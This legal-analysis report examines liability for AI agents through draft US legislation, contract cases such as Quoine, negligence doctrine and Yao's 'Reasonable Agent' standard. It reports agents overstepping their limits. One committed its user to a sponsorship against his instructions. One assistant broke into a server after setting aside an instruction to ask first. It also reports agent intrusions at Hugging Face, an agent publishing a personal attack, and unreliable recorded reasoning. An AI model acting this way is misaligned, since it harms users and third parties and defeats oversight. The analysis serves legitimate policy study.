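- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request;
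- not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express permission.

No contract or consent form can waive these duties. The draft's wording comes close to making software a legal actor, but the sanctions fall on the provider, which must take reasonable measures to ensure that its software complies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could seek penalties, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The draft is unclear about whether a provider is responsible for a single disloyal purchase by its software. One clause lets the FTC deregister a provider whose software has breached a duty, while another attributes only a "pattern or practice" of breaches to the provider. The draft does not give users a right to sue.

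Disloyalty may also be hard to prove. Goodman points out that shoppers weigh price against quality, ethics and status, and that an AI agent may have to guess how a user would weigh them. A plausible wrong guess can look much like favouritism. For the $450 purchase, an interaction log showing both offers would be strong evidence of disloyalty. But if the AI agent had chosen a more expensive hotel because it was closer to a station, the log might not show whether the choice was disloyal, especially since an AI agent's recorded explanation of its choice is not reliable.

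According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also does not specify when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if a properly identified agent acts without authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive room than the user expected, the agent may have breached its duty to the user, but the bill would not determine whether the user still has to pay the hotel.

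### Registration and identification

These duties are of little use if nobody can tell whose AI agent breached them. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has proposed a legal regime for registering and identifying AI agents. Company registers and vehicle number plates similarly let a stranger find someone who can be held responsible.

Blycha and colleagues explain that existing technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether its authority was validly granted. Under their proposed system, an AI agent would have a legal identity without being a legal person. A registry would tie each agent to at least one identified legal person, who would be able to withdraw the agent's authority. Machine-readable legal terms would be attached to the agent, and software would check its actions against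 those terms while it operated.

Warner's bill is less ambitious. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a registry for trusted AI agents, but under the June draft providers would register rather than agents, and the FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance. If a recognised independent body certified a provider's software, it would be presumed to comply, though others could rebut that presumption with evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would find or develop standards for verifying an AI agent's identity.

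Registration works best when a platform requires it for access, because the platform can then turn away an AI agent that has no valid identifier. It works less well against an AI agent that bypasses that check. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not deal with AI agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. The roughly 700 AI agents that attacked Hugging Face got in through security flaws. Hugging Face could have used a registry to find out whose they were only if each had carried an identifier that it could not remove.

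### Conflicting laws and other people's interests

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an AI agent should follow, but they give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. They would consider letting an agent take some legal risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports discussions among more than forty scholars and is not a consensus statement.

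Conflicts between countries' laws are especially awkward. Suppose a journalist asks an AI agent to publish criticism of a foreign government that criminalizes such criticism. If the agent always follows the stricter law, that government can censor the journalist abroad. If it follows only the law of the user's country, it may ignore laws that protect people elsewhere from fraud or hacking. O'Keefe and colleagues defend using the law to guide AI partly on the grounds that democratic legislatures enact it, but this gives little reason to obey a dictator's censorship law.

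When the law is vague, an AI agent that refused every legally doubtful request would be of little use, but one that resolved every doubt in its user's favour would act much like one built to obey its user regardless of the law. Blycha and colleagues propose giving each AI agent a clause that applies the current law relevant to each act. This could keep the agent up to date with the law, but it cannot stop two countries from both claiming jurisdiction. It seems better for the deployer, who, unlike the agent, can be sued, to decide in advance which countries' laws apply and how much legal risk is acceptable, and to have the agent refer other cases to a human.

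Under both agency law and law-following AI, an agent must put the law ahead of its user's interests, but it need not do the same for other people's interests in general. If a diner asks for the best available table on Friday, her AI agent might book tables at 20 restaurants and cancel 19 of them an hour before dinner. This may be lawful and serves the diner well, but it leaves 19 restaurants with empty tables. Riedl and Desai argue that AI agents should disclose whom they represent, so that a business can decide whether to deal with that person and knows who is liable in a dispute. Disclosure would let a restaurant turn away a diner with a record of cancellations, but only after some restaurants had lost money.

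Warner's draft leaves it to a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals on harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. The draft's duty of care is not expressly limited to the user, so a prudent AI agent might have to consider the restaurants too. But the draft provides for complaints to the FTC only from users, large platforms and custodial user agents, so a restaurant would have to persuade one of them to complain on its behalf.

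## Contracts, payments and statements made by an AI agent

Senator Warner's bill would leave existing law to decide whether a user must pay for a hotel room that her AI agent should not have booked. Under agency law, the answer depends on how much authority the user gave the agent, or appeared to give it. Electronic commerce statutes treat the AI agent as equipment, so a contract made through it is the user's own. The statutory approach is simpler, but it can leave users worse off than if they had employed a person, because someone who uses a tool cannot easily argue that the tool exceeded its authority.

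### Authority, and what software lacks

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agency relationship requires both parties' consent and control by the principal. Software cannot consent. Control is less of a problem, because a user can restrict an AI agent's permissions more tightly than most employers restrict their staff, though few users monitor the agent around the clock. The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and treats it as an instrument of the person using it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated.

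Authority determines which of a legal agent's acts bind the principal. *Actual authority* covers what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. Some of this authority is implied; in Riedl and Desai's example, a person told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. Courts have no established way to decide what an AI agent "reasonably believes", so they would probably have to ask what a sensible person would have understood from the same instructions.

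*Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and the principal's own words or conduct led to that belief. It does not depend on the legal agent's consent or state of mind, so courts could extend it to software more easily than any other part of agency law. If a company has honoured 50 orders from its purchasing AI agent, a supplier has good reason to believe the next order is authorised, but the AI agent's own assurance that it has authority would not be enough.

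### Software as the user's instrument

Courts held people to contracts made by their machines long before AI agents existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) draws on two English examples. In a 1971 car park case, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In 2007 the High Court considered software that issued insurance policies using criteria the insurers had set in advance. Each policy bound the insurer even if nobody at the company yet knew about it.

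American legislation takes a similar approach. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute adopted by every state except New York, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", although such a program is not a legal agent. Section 14, which appears in West Virginia's code as *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a human.

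Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither statute specifies whether an action is attributable when an AI agent has ignored its instructions.

Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction, provided the system gave no chance to correct the mistake and the individual acts promptly. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 on an automated order page might therefore be able to cancel the order. This rule doesn't cover an error by the individual's own agent, so a customer whose AI agent orders 100 instead of 10 would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

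The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) deals with unexpected actions more directly in Article 7 of its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The article lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person cannot deny responsibility solely because the outcome was unexpected.

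Under an exception in Article 8, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose an AI agent orders 10,000 printer cartridges for an office of five people. A supplier familiar with the office could not hold it to the order, but a wholesaler that often receives orders of that size from strangers probably could.

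This is a sensible compromise, because it gives the other party a reason to query an order that looks wrong. But a model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) reports that more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted laws based on UNCITRAL's older texts on electronic commerce. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth model law is meant to speed adoption of the more recent texts. Businesses can already put similar rules in their contracts, and the European Law Institute is considering standard wording in a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

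### Trades at 250 times the market rate

*Quoine* shows how hard it can be to escape a contract made by two computers. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell to keep the market active. Its pricing program copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program, which lost access to those prices and stopped placing new orders.

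As the orders on the exchange ran out, its software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading company whose own software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, but Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote B2C2's software, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for when it found too few orders.

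The computers made 13 trades on 19 April. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Under Quoine's rules, completed trades were irreversible. Quoine had also published a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

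Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, which can release one party from a contract when the other knew about the mistake. In Singapore, the contract is void at common law only if the other party actually knew. Equity is more flexible, and a court can set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected the defence by four to one. The majority did not regard the customers' assumption that the exchange would work properly as a mistake about a term of the contract. No human had known about the trades as they happened, so to assess what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he had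 set out to exploit such mistakes.

The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. If he had learned of the fault that night and left the software running to profit from it, the result might have been different.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought if told of the trades and the state of the market. The answer was easy, because when Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have set the trades aside in equity, which could still protect an innocent buyer if B2C2's software had already resold the bitcoin.

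The majority's rule gives traders more certainty. They had chosen a system in which nobody would review a trade before it became final, and a right to review trades afterward could put thousands of later deals in doubt. But in this case the rule also gave B2C2 a large windfall, even though nobody had resold anything and the trades were easy to reverse.

### When nobody programmed the decision

The majority limited its test to *deterministic* software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so it made sense to ask him why. Nobody makes that kind of choice in advance for an AI agent that negotiates using a language model.

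Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent is buying steel, and a salesperson at the supplier types $40 a tonne instead of $400. The agent writes in its reasoning that the price is probably a typing error, and accepts at once. The model developer knew nothing about steel, the system builder wrote general instructions on negotiation, and the manufacturer asked only for a low price. If the court looks for a person who knew about the mistake, it will find nobody, and the contract will stand. If a human buyer had noticed the same error and kept quiet, the supplier could have escaped the contract.

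A court could close this gap by stretching the majority's test, which requires only that the programmer foresaw a type of mistake. A builder who designed an AI agent to accept obviously mispriced offers would meet that requirement, but most builders would not have considered the question. A court could also borrow from agency law, which generally treats a principal as knowing what its human agent knows. The manufacturer would then "know" whatever its AI agent's log recorded about the price. This seems fair in the steel example, but recorded reasoning can be unreliable, and the rule would favour companies that kept poor records.

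Mance's test avoids these problems because it does not require anyone to have known of the mistake. Any steel trader would see that $40 was an error. The test would be less useful if the price were $350, which might be a mistake or just a good offer. It is still the better test for AI agents, at least where the error is obvious and the parties can undo the deal before anyone else relies on it.

*Quoine* also leaves a user some grounds to dispute what her own AI agent did. The majority thought the traders had accepted whatever their software did, at least within its programmed parameters, and both sides agreed that the programs had worked as designed. A user whose agent acted against a clear instruction can argue that she did not accept that action. The argument is weaker if she gave the agent a vague goal and no spending limit.

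### Statements to customers and the public

Courts have been quicker to hold companies responsible for their systems' statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, but the policy elsewhere on its website did not allow this. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts Air Canada's defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this defence, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded the passenger about C$650 for a careless false statement.

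In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. As Schneier reports, Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. Unlike an ordinary list of links to other people's writing, a summary restates that writing in new words, and the court attributed those words to Google.

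Neither decision settles the law elsewhere. The Canadian tribunal handles small claims and does not bind other courts, and the German ruling may be overturned on appeal. But both rejected the argument that people should have checked what the AI told them, which companies are likely to raise often. Rejecting it was reasonable, because Air Canada could correct its chatbot far more easily than its passengers could compare each answer with the rest of the website.

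Errors in its AI summaries could cost Google a lot of money. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and estimates that this amounts to 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That estimate is probably too high, because it is based on every search producing a summary. Most of the errors do no harm, but some are serious. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

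Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He reasons that a company is bound when its human agent signs a contract in its name, and that using software should make no difference. But a human agent binds the company only within actual or apparent authority. If a customer talks a car dealer's chatbot into selling a new car for $1, the chatbot's statement counts as the dealer's, but the customer has no reasonable ground for believing that the dealer meant it. To decide whether there is a contract, a court must therefore ask both whether the words can be attributed to the company and how the other side could reasonably have understood them.

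### Purchases on the user's card

Payments add a bank or card company to the dispute. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A user who asks for eggs probably implies that she wants a good price, but during a shortage it is hard to say what price is too high. Visa and OpenAI have announced that they will build AI agents to shop for users, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases the user did not want.

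American law gives little help to a user whose AI agent buys eggs without her approval. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by another person who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. An AI agent is not a person, the user gave it the card details, and she received the eggs. A card company could still choose to promise refunds, and may have to if it wants people to trust these products.

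### The Davos sponsorship

In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, the agent contacted people connected with the event while he slept and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

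No court has considered the case, and a Swiss court might apply Swiss law, but the American rules show what would matter. We assume that the messages contained a definite agreement and that the businessman was entitled to make it for the organisers.

The organisers would prefer to treat the AI agent as Heyneman's instrument. Under UETA, a contract can exist even though Heyneman was asleep. If the messages were sent from Heyneman's account in his name, the businessman had no reason to think he was dealing with anyone else. He could fairly say that Heyneman had accepted his offer.

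Heyneman would prefer the court to apply agency law. He had asked for a speaking slot, or at least some meetings. His AI agent clearly had *actual authority* to send messages, and might have had it to agree to a small registration fee. It did not have actual authority to commit him to about $31,000, and Yao also concludes that this commitment fell outside his request. If the AI agent had introduced itself as software, the organisers would need to show *apparent authority*, but nothing in the reported facts suggests that Heyneman had told them it could spend money for him.

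*Mistake* would probably not help Heyneman. The businessman was human, so a court could ask what he himself knew and would not need *Quoine*'s test of what a programmer knew. The price of a sponsorship is not obviously an error in the way that 10 bitcoin for an ether was, so even Mance's reasonable trader might have noticed nothing odd. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law would fail for the same reason. Even if Heyneman did not expect the commitment, the article applies only if the businessman had grounds to realise that.

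*Ratification* happens when a principal who knows the important facts later approves an unauthorised act, in words or by conduct. It applies to the whole transaction, so Heyneman could not keep the benefits of a sponsorship and reject the bill. He told the organisers that he could not pay, which does not quite deny that he owed the money but hardly amounts to approval. The €4,000 looks like the price of a separate deal to attend.

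A few different facts could change each answer:

| Issue | Would help the organisers | Would help Heyneman |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | He had set a budget of 25,000 francs | His instructions ruled out any payment |
| Apparent authority | He had told them that the AI agent was handling his arrangements | The AI agent had said that he must approve any costs |
| Mistake | Other sponsors paid a similar price | The businessman saw that the AI agent had confused a sponsorship with a free speaking slot |
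| Ratification | He used the sponsor's speaking slot, knowing its price | He paid a deposit before learning what it was for |

On the reported facts, Heyneman should win if the businessman knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but could well lose if the messages appeared to come from Heyneman himself. This distinction is defensible because people can ask a user to confirm a large commitment when they know they are negotiating with his software, but have no reason to ask when the acceptance appears to come from him personally.

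If Heyneman had sent a human assistant who exceeded her authority, the organisers could usually have claimed their loss from the assistant. With an AI agent, the loss would stay with the organisers unless they could recover it from another company. The AI agent ran on Tasklet, a product of the startup Shortwave. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, suggests letting a bot draft any number of emails but requiring it to check with the user before sending one. That check would have prevented the dispute. Whether Shortwave would be liable for not requiring it would depend on the company's contract with Heyneman and on the law of negligence.

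## Liability for fault: negligence, vicarious liability and intent

The startup behind the Davos AI agent sold a product that could agree to a five-figure payment while its user slept. Anyone suing such a company in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and a loss that is not too *remote*, meaning that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of loss. AI agents make all four harder to prove. Even so, most members of IMDA's working group in Singapore thought courts could deal with many cases under existing contract and negligence law. They were more worried about how much it would cost claimants to prove their cases.

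### Duty and breach

A company that sells an AI agent normally owes its customers some care, but its duty to strangers is less certain. In Alice's case, Company Y had no dealings with the cloud provider Z or with the people whose documents leaked. The Singapore group generally agreed that Y could have foreseen that its carelessness might harm them. Singapore's courts also require *proximity*, a sufficiently close and direct relationship, and if Y owed a duty to Z, it might owe one to the whole world. Some members replied that control creates proximity, because a company that decides where an AI agent can act should consider the people it might harm. This is a good argument against Y, which gave its assistant a web browser and offered the assistant to the public.

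Many legal systems are also reluctant to recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. This may be an obstacle for a business that loses money because of a purchasing program, but not for a pedestrian whose leg a delivery robot breaks.

If there is a duty, the court asks what precautions were reasonable. The group started from what each party controlled.

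| Party | Precautions the group considered | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions; add guardrails against illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use |
| Tool provider | Block websites known to be harmful | The browser tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Test for illegal or unsafe actions; give users a way to approve steps; disclose remaining risks | A general warning that AI agents are unpredictable tells users little |
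| Alice | Tell the assistant to ask first; monitor it | Constant monitoring is a heavy burden |
| Cloud provider Z | Use industry-standard security; perhaps add tests that keep software out | It may not have expected AI agents to use its service |

Alice has a strong defence. The group suggested comparing her with a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had told the assistant to ask before any sensitive step. Z had taken standard precautions. Otherwise, a court could have reduced its compensation for *contributory negligence*, and the people whose data leaked might have sued Z as well.

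Company Y is more exposed to liability. Alice's instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow, and Y could have written ordinary code that blocked certain actions until she approved them. But the group could not say how many safeguards would have been enough, and it recognised that meaningful human approval becomes harder as AI agents work faster. One suggestion was to keep approval for important decisions and only monitor routine ones.

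### Putting numbers on reasonable care

American courts sometimes use a formula to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York Harbor. He reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

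Suppose a shopping AI agent could ask its user to confirm each purchase, at a cost of $2, mostly in the user's time. Without confirmation, one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and causes a loss of $5,000. The expected loss per purchase (P × L) is therefore $5, which is more than the $2 cost of confirmation, so a company that leaves out the step is negligent.

This assumes that the step catches every bad purchase. Yao warns that people may get used to confirmation requests, and a user who has approved 50 purchases in a row may not read the next request. If the step prevented only 30% of the losses, it would save $1.50 per purchase and would not be worth $2. The company could instead ask only about purchases above $500. If there are 50 of these in every 1,000, and they include the one that goes wrong, the step costs $100 and saves an expected $1,500, even if it prevents only 30% of the losses.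 A company that had considered only the more expensive version could still be negligent.

The main weakness of the formula is that P may be unknown. A fully effective step that costs $2 a purchase is worthwhile if more than one purchase in 2,500 would otherwise go wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 2,500, the company would need about 7,500 test purchases without a failure, and it would have to repeat at least some of them after each change to the model. The tests would also have to resemble real purchases, including those where somebody tries to trick the AI agent.

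L can be just as uncertain, because identity theft and damage to a reputation have no market price. The formula also treats 1,000 losses of $5,000 as equal to one loss of $5 million, although a small company might survive the first and go bankrupt after the second. Judges and juries seldom do the arithmetic. They are more likely to consider what careful companies in the same business do, including whether they follow recognised standards.

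### Causation and the autonomy defence

A claimant must next show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The break-in at Z could have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's instructions or a combination. In its written reasoning, the assistant mentioned her instruction to ask first and then set it aside, so clearer wording would probably not have helped. But such reasoning can be unreliable, and the Singapore group was unsure how much weight a court should give it.

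Experts can examine ordinary code, at some expense, if the developer hands it over. The learned parts of a model are harder to assess because there is no agreed standard for how many training examples are enough and no easy way to check that people labelled them correctly. Some members thought this made it almost impossible for a claimant to pinpoint the fault. Others replied that courts already deal with difficult technical evidence and can divide liability between several careless parties.

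Experiments could sometimes prove causation without anyone having to explain the model's inner workings. Suppose Y's engineers repeated Alice's task 1,000 times with an approval check written in code and 1,000 times without it. If the assistant broke into the server once with the check and eight times without it, the missing check probably explains seven of every eight break-ins that occur without it. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities could accept that as proof. The claimant would still need access to the same version of the model, which the defendant controls. The group discussed record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions in the claimant's favour as ways to correct that imbalance.

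A defendant might also argue that the AI agent's own decision was the real cause of the harm. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, rules out this defence. Its effect is limited because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In California, Company Y could not escape liability by arguing that the assistant had acted autonomously, but it could use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the break-in.

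### Foreseeing the risk, the type and the manner of harm

"Nobody could have predicted this" sounds like a good defence for the maker of an unpredictable system. It is often a poor one, because the law usually does not require a defendant to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. The Singapore group distinguished three things that a defendant might foresee:

- The *risk* that somebody will suffer harm helps to determine whether there is a duty of care.
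- The *type* of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, limits what the claimant can recover.
- The *manner* in which it happens is generally irrelevant.

The usual authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963. Workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy took one to explore the manhole, the lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. The defendant was liable because the workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though they could not have foreseen the explosion.

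The group applied the same reasoning to an AI agent that trades for a company and steals from other people's accounts. The company might not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen financial losses from bad trades. This reasoning may be too generous to claimants. If the type of harm is "financial loss", almost any loss that software causes is foreseeable, and the test no longer limits liability. If the type is "loss from theft", the claimant may get nothing. The outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the harm, and there is no precise rule for that.

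In Alice's case, Company Y would argue that breaking into a server was a wildly disproportionate response to a full class. Some members replied that everyone in the industry knows AI agents do unexpected things, so their unpredictability is foreseeable. Yao accepts a version of this argument as a basis for a duty of care, but points out that it does not help a court divide fault between the user and the companies. It also does not settle which types of harm are foreseeable.

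Y's defence was stronger when IMDA published its paper in May 2026 than it is now. Since OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that July, a company selling an AI agent with similar abilities can hardly claim it had no reason to expect an intrusion. Identity theft using the leaked data is one step further removed from the intrusion, but a court might well find it foreseeable too, because preventing such theft is one of the main reasons for protecting personal data.

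### The same break-in under strict liability

The group considered how Alice's case would change if Z and the other victims did not have to prove carelessness. The law could make the model developer, system builder and deployer jointly liable, so that a claimant could sue any of them. The one that paid could then recover part of the money from the others, according to how much control each had. Disputes about training data and system design would still be slow and technical, but the victims would not have to wait for them to be settled. Alternatively, the law could require one company always to pay first, chosen because it is the richest or the closest to the user.

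Members disagreed about whether strict liability was a good idea. Supporters thought it would compensate victims faster, make users more confident and encourage companies to limit what their products can do. Opponents replied that courts have usually reserved it for hazardous activities and defective products, which have clearer boundaries than a general-purpose assistant. They feared that unlimited liability would keep companies out of some markets. They also said that users would have less reason to be careful and that careful companies would be treated like careless ones.

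The last objection is only partly right. A careful company would be liable on the same terms as a careless one, but it would cause fewer accidents and so pay less. The concern about unlimited liability is more serious. The group discussed several compromises, including a cap on damages, strict liability only for high-risk uses or consumer products, and a limit based on how directly the harm followed. A one-step limit might compensate Z but not the people whose identities thieves stole, even though they are less able to absorb the loss. The group made no recommendation.

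### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

If a human assistant had broken into Z's servers to do her job, Z might have been able to sue her employer even if the employer had been careful. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its deployer would be vicariously liable.

Courts have extended vicarious liability before. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court held a Catholic teaching order liable for its members' abuse of children, although it did not employ them. That decision changed which relationships can give rise to vicarious liability, but the wrongdoers were still human. When an AI agent is involved, ordinary vicarious liability can apply if an employee carelessly gave the agent too much access, but it fails if no human was careless.

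Proposals such as the Rhode Island bill of 2025 would extend liability by holding the AI agent's conduct to a human standard. Suppose an AI agent managing a building puts a lift back into service despite a report that the brakes are faulty, and a visitor is injured. Under ordinary negligence law, the visitor must show that someone carelessly designed, configured or supervised the system. Under such a proposal, the court would ask only whether a reasonable building manager would have ignored the report.

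This question is much simpler, and the visitor would not need an expert on language models. Comparing the agent with a human works less well when no human could do the job. An AI agent might read 10,000 maintenance reports in an hour and miss one. That is a better record than any manager's, but the missed report could still lead to someone being injured in the lift. A court would have to choose whether to judge the agent against a human or against a good AI agent, and the second standard would require much of the technical evidence that the extension was meant to avoid.

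### When the vendor is the legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in California's federal courts, uses agency law differently. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it only supplied software, and that the employers had made the decisions.

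In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of Mobley's case against Workday to continue. American laws against employment discrimination also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, deciding which applicants to reject. The alleged legal agent was the company, not its software. The judge contrasted Workday with a supplier of simple tools such as spreadsheets, to which employers do not delegate decisions. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims go ahead as a nationwide collective action.

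The decision gives claimants a way to sue vendors directly, and vendors can afford to pay. IMDA's paper lists the case among the laws that might make system builders responsible for outcomes such as discriminatory hiring. But the judge was only deciding whether the claims could proceed, and she relied on the wording of particular statutes. Mobley also does not have to show that Workday intended to discriminate, because the claims concern *disparate impact*, where a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. Courts might therefore not treat vendors as legal agents in ordinary negligence cases.

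### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao would keep liability based mainly on fault but change what courts examine. Yao classifies cases by who planned the harmful step, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan together.

| Relationship | Example | Closest human parallel | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person controls every step | Text editing | None | The developer, if the tool is defective |
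| A person sets a goal and the AI agent chooses the means | The Davos sponsorship | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| A person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | A professional who consults an expert | The lawyers, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
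| The AI replaces the person's goal | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer |

To classify a case, a court would use the interaction log to check whether the user had set an overall goal and whether a chain of smaller goals led from it to the harmful step. It would also check whether the step was within the AI agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and the user had not confirmed it.

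Under the resulting "Reasonable Agent" standard, developers would have to build in four safeguards:

- *Confirmation:* the AI agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval first.
- *Transparency:* it shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone may rely on its advice.
- *Grounding:* the system regularly checks that the AI agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
- *Logging:* the company keeps the interaction log in a form that reveals tampering.

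Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations. Yao wants similar checks before actions with legal consequences, such as large payments or factual claims about real people. A user could switch to an autonomous mode and accept more of the blame, but a general permission to "send replies" would not cover defamation.

One of Yao's own cases fits the standard well. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had let it write blog posts without review. Publishing is a distinct action that software can detect, so a confirmation step could have stopped the post.

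Alice's case is a harder test of Yao's scheme. The assistant broke into Z's servers to book her class, so it was still pursuing her goal, but the scheme would treat the break-in as an unauthorised means. Alice would probably not be liable, which seems right. But a break-in may consist of many steps that look ordinary individually, and the confirmation check has to detect that together they are high-risk. The assistant recognised this in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. A separate program monitoring that reasoning might have caught the break-in, but only if the reasoning was accurate.

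The comparison with contractors also has a flaw. A client is usually not liable for a contractor's wrongs, partly because the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent has no money, so Yao moves the liability to the developer or deployer. Suppose a debt collector buys a general-purpose AI agent and tells it only to recover as much money as possible. If the agent harasses people, the collector could argue that it did not control the agent's methods. The collector would be better off giving vague instructions than careful ones. Courts could avoid this by treating a business's failure to set limits as negligence in itself.

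Yao acknowledges that the companies most likely to be sued also control the logs. If records are missing or incomplete, a court could assume that they would have hurt the company's case, or require the company to disprove fault. This rule is sensible and would be useful even in courts that rejected the rest of the scheme. No court has tested the scheme, and it cannot compensate anyone if the liable company has no money.

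### Intent in computer-crime law

In mid-2026, AI models that developers were testing entered other companies' systems and government websites without permission. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal statute against hacking, fits these incidents badly. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation and knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, but nobody at the AI companies had told the models to break in.

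An American company can commit a crime through an employee who acts within the scope of the job. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident. In his view, the result would read like an indictment with a confession. The employee's intent would count as the company's, but an AI agent has no intent that the law recognises, so the company may have committed no crime.

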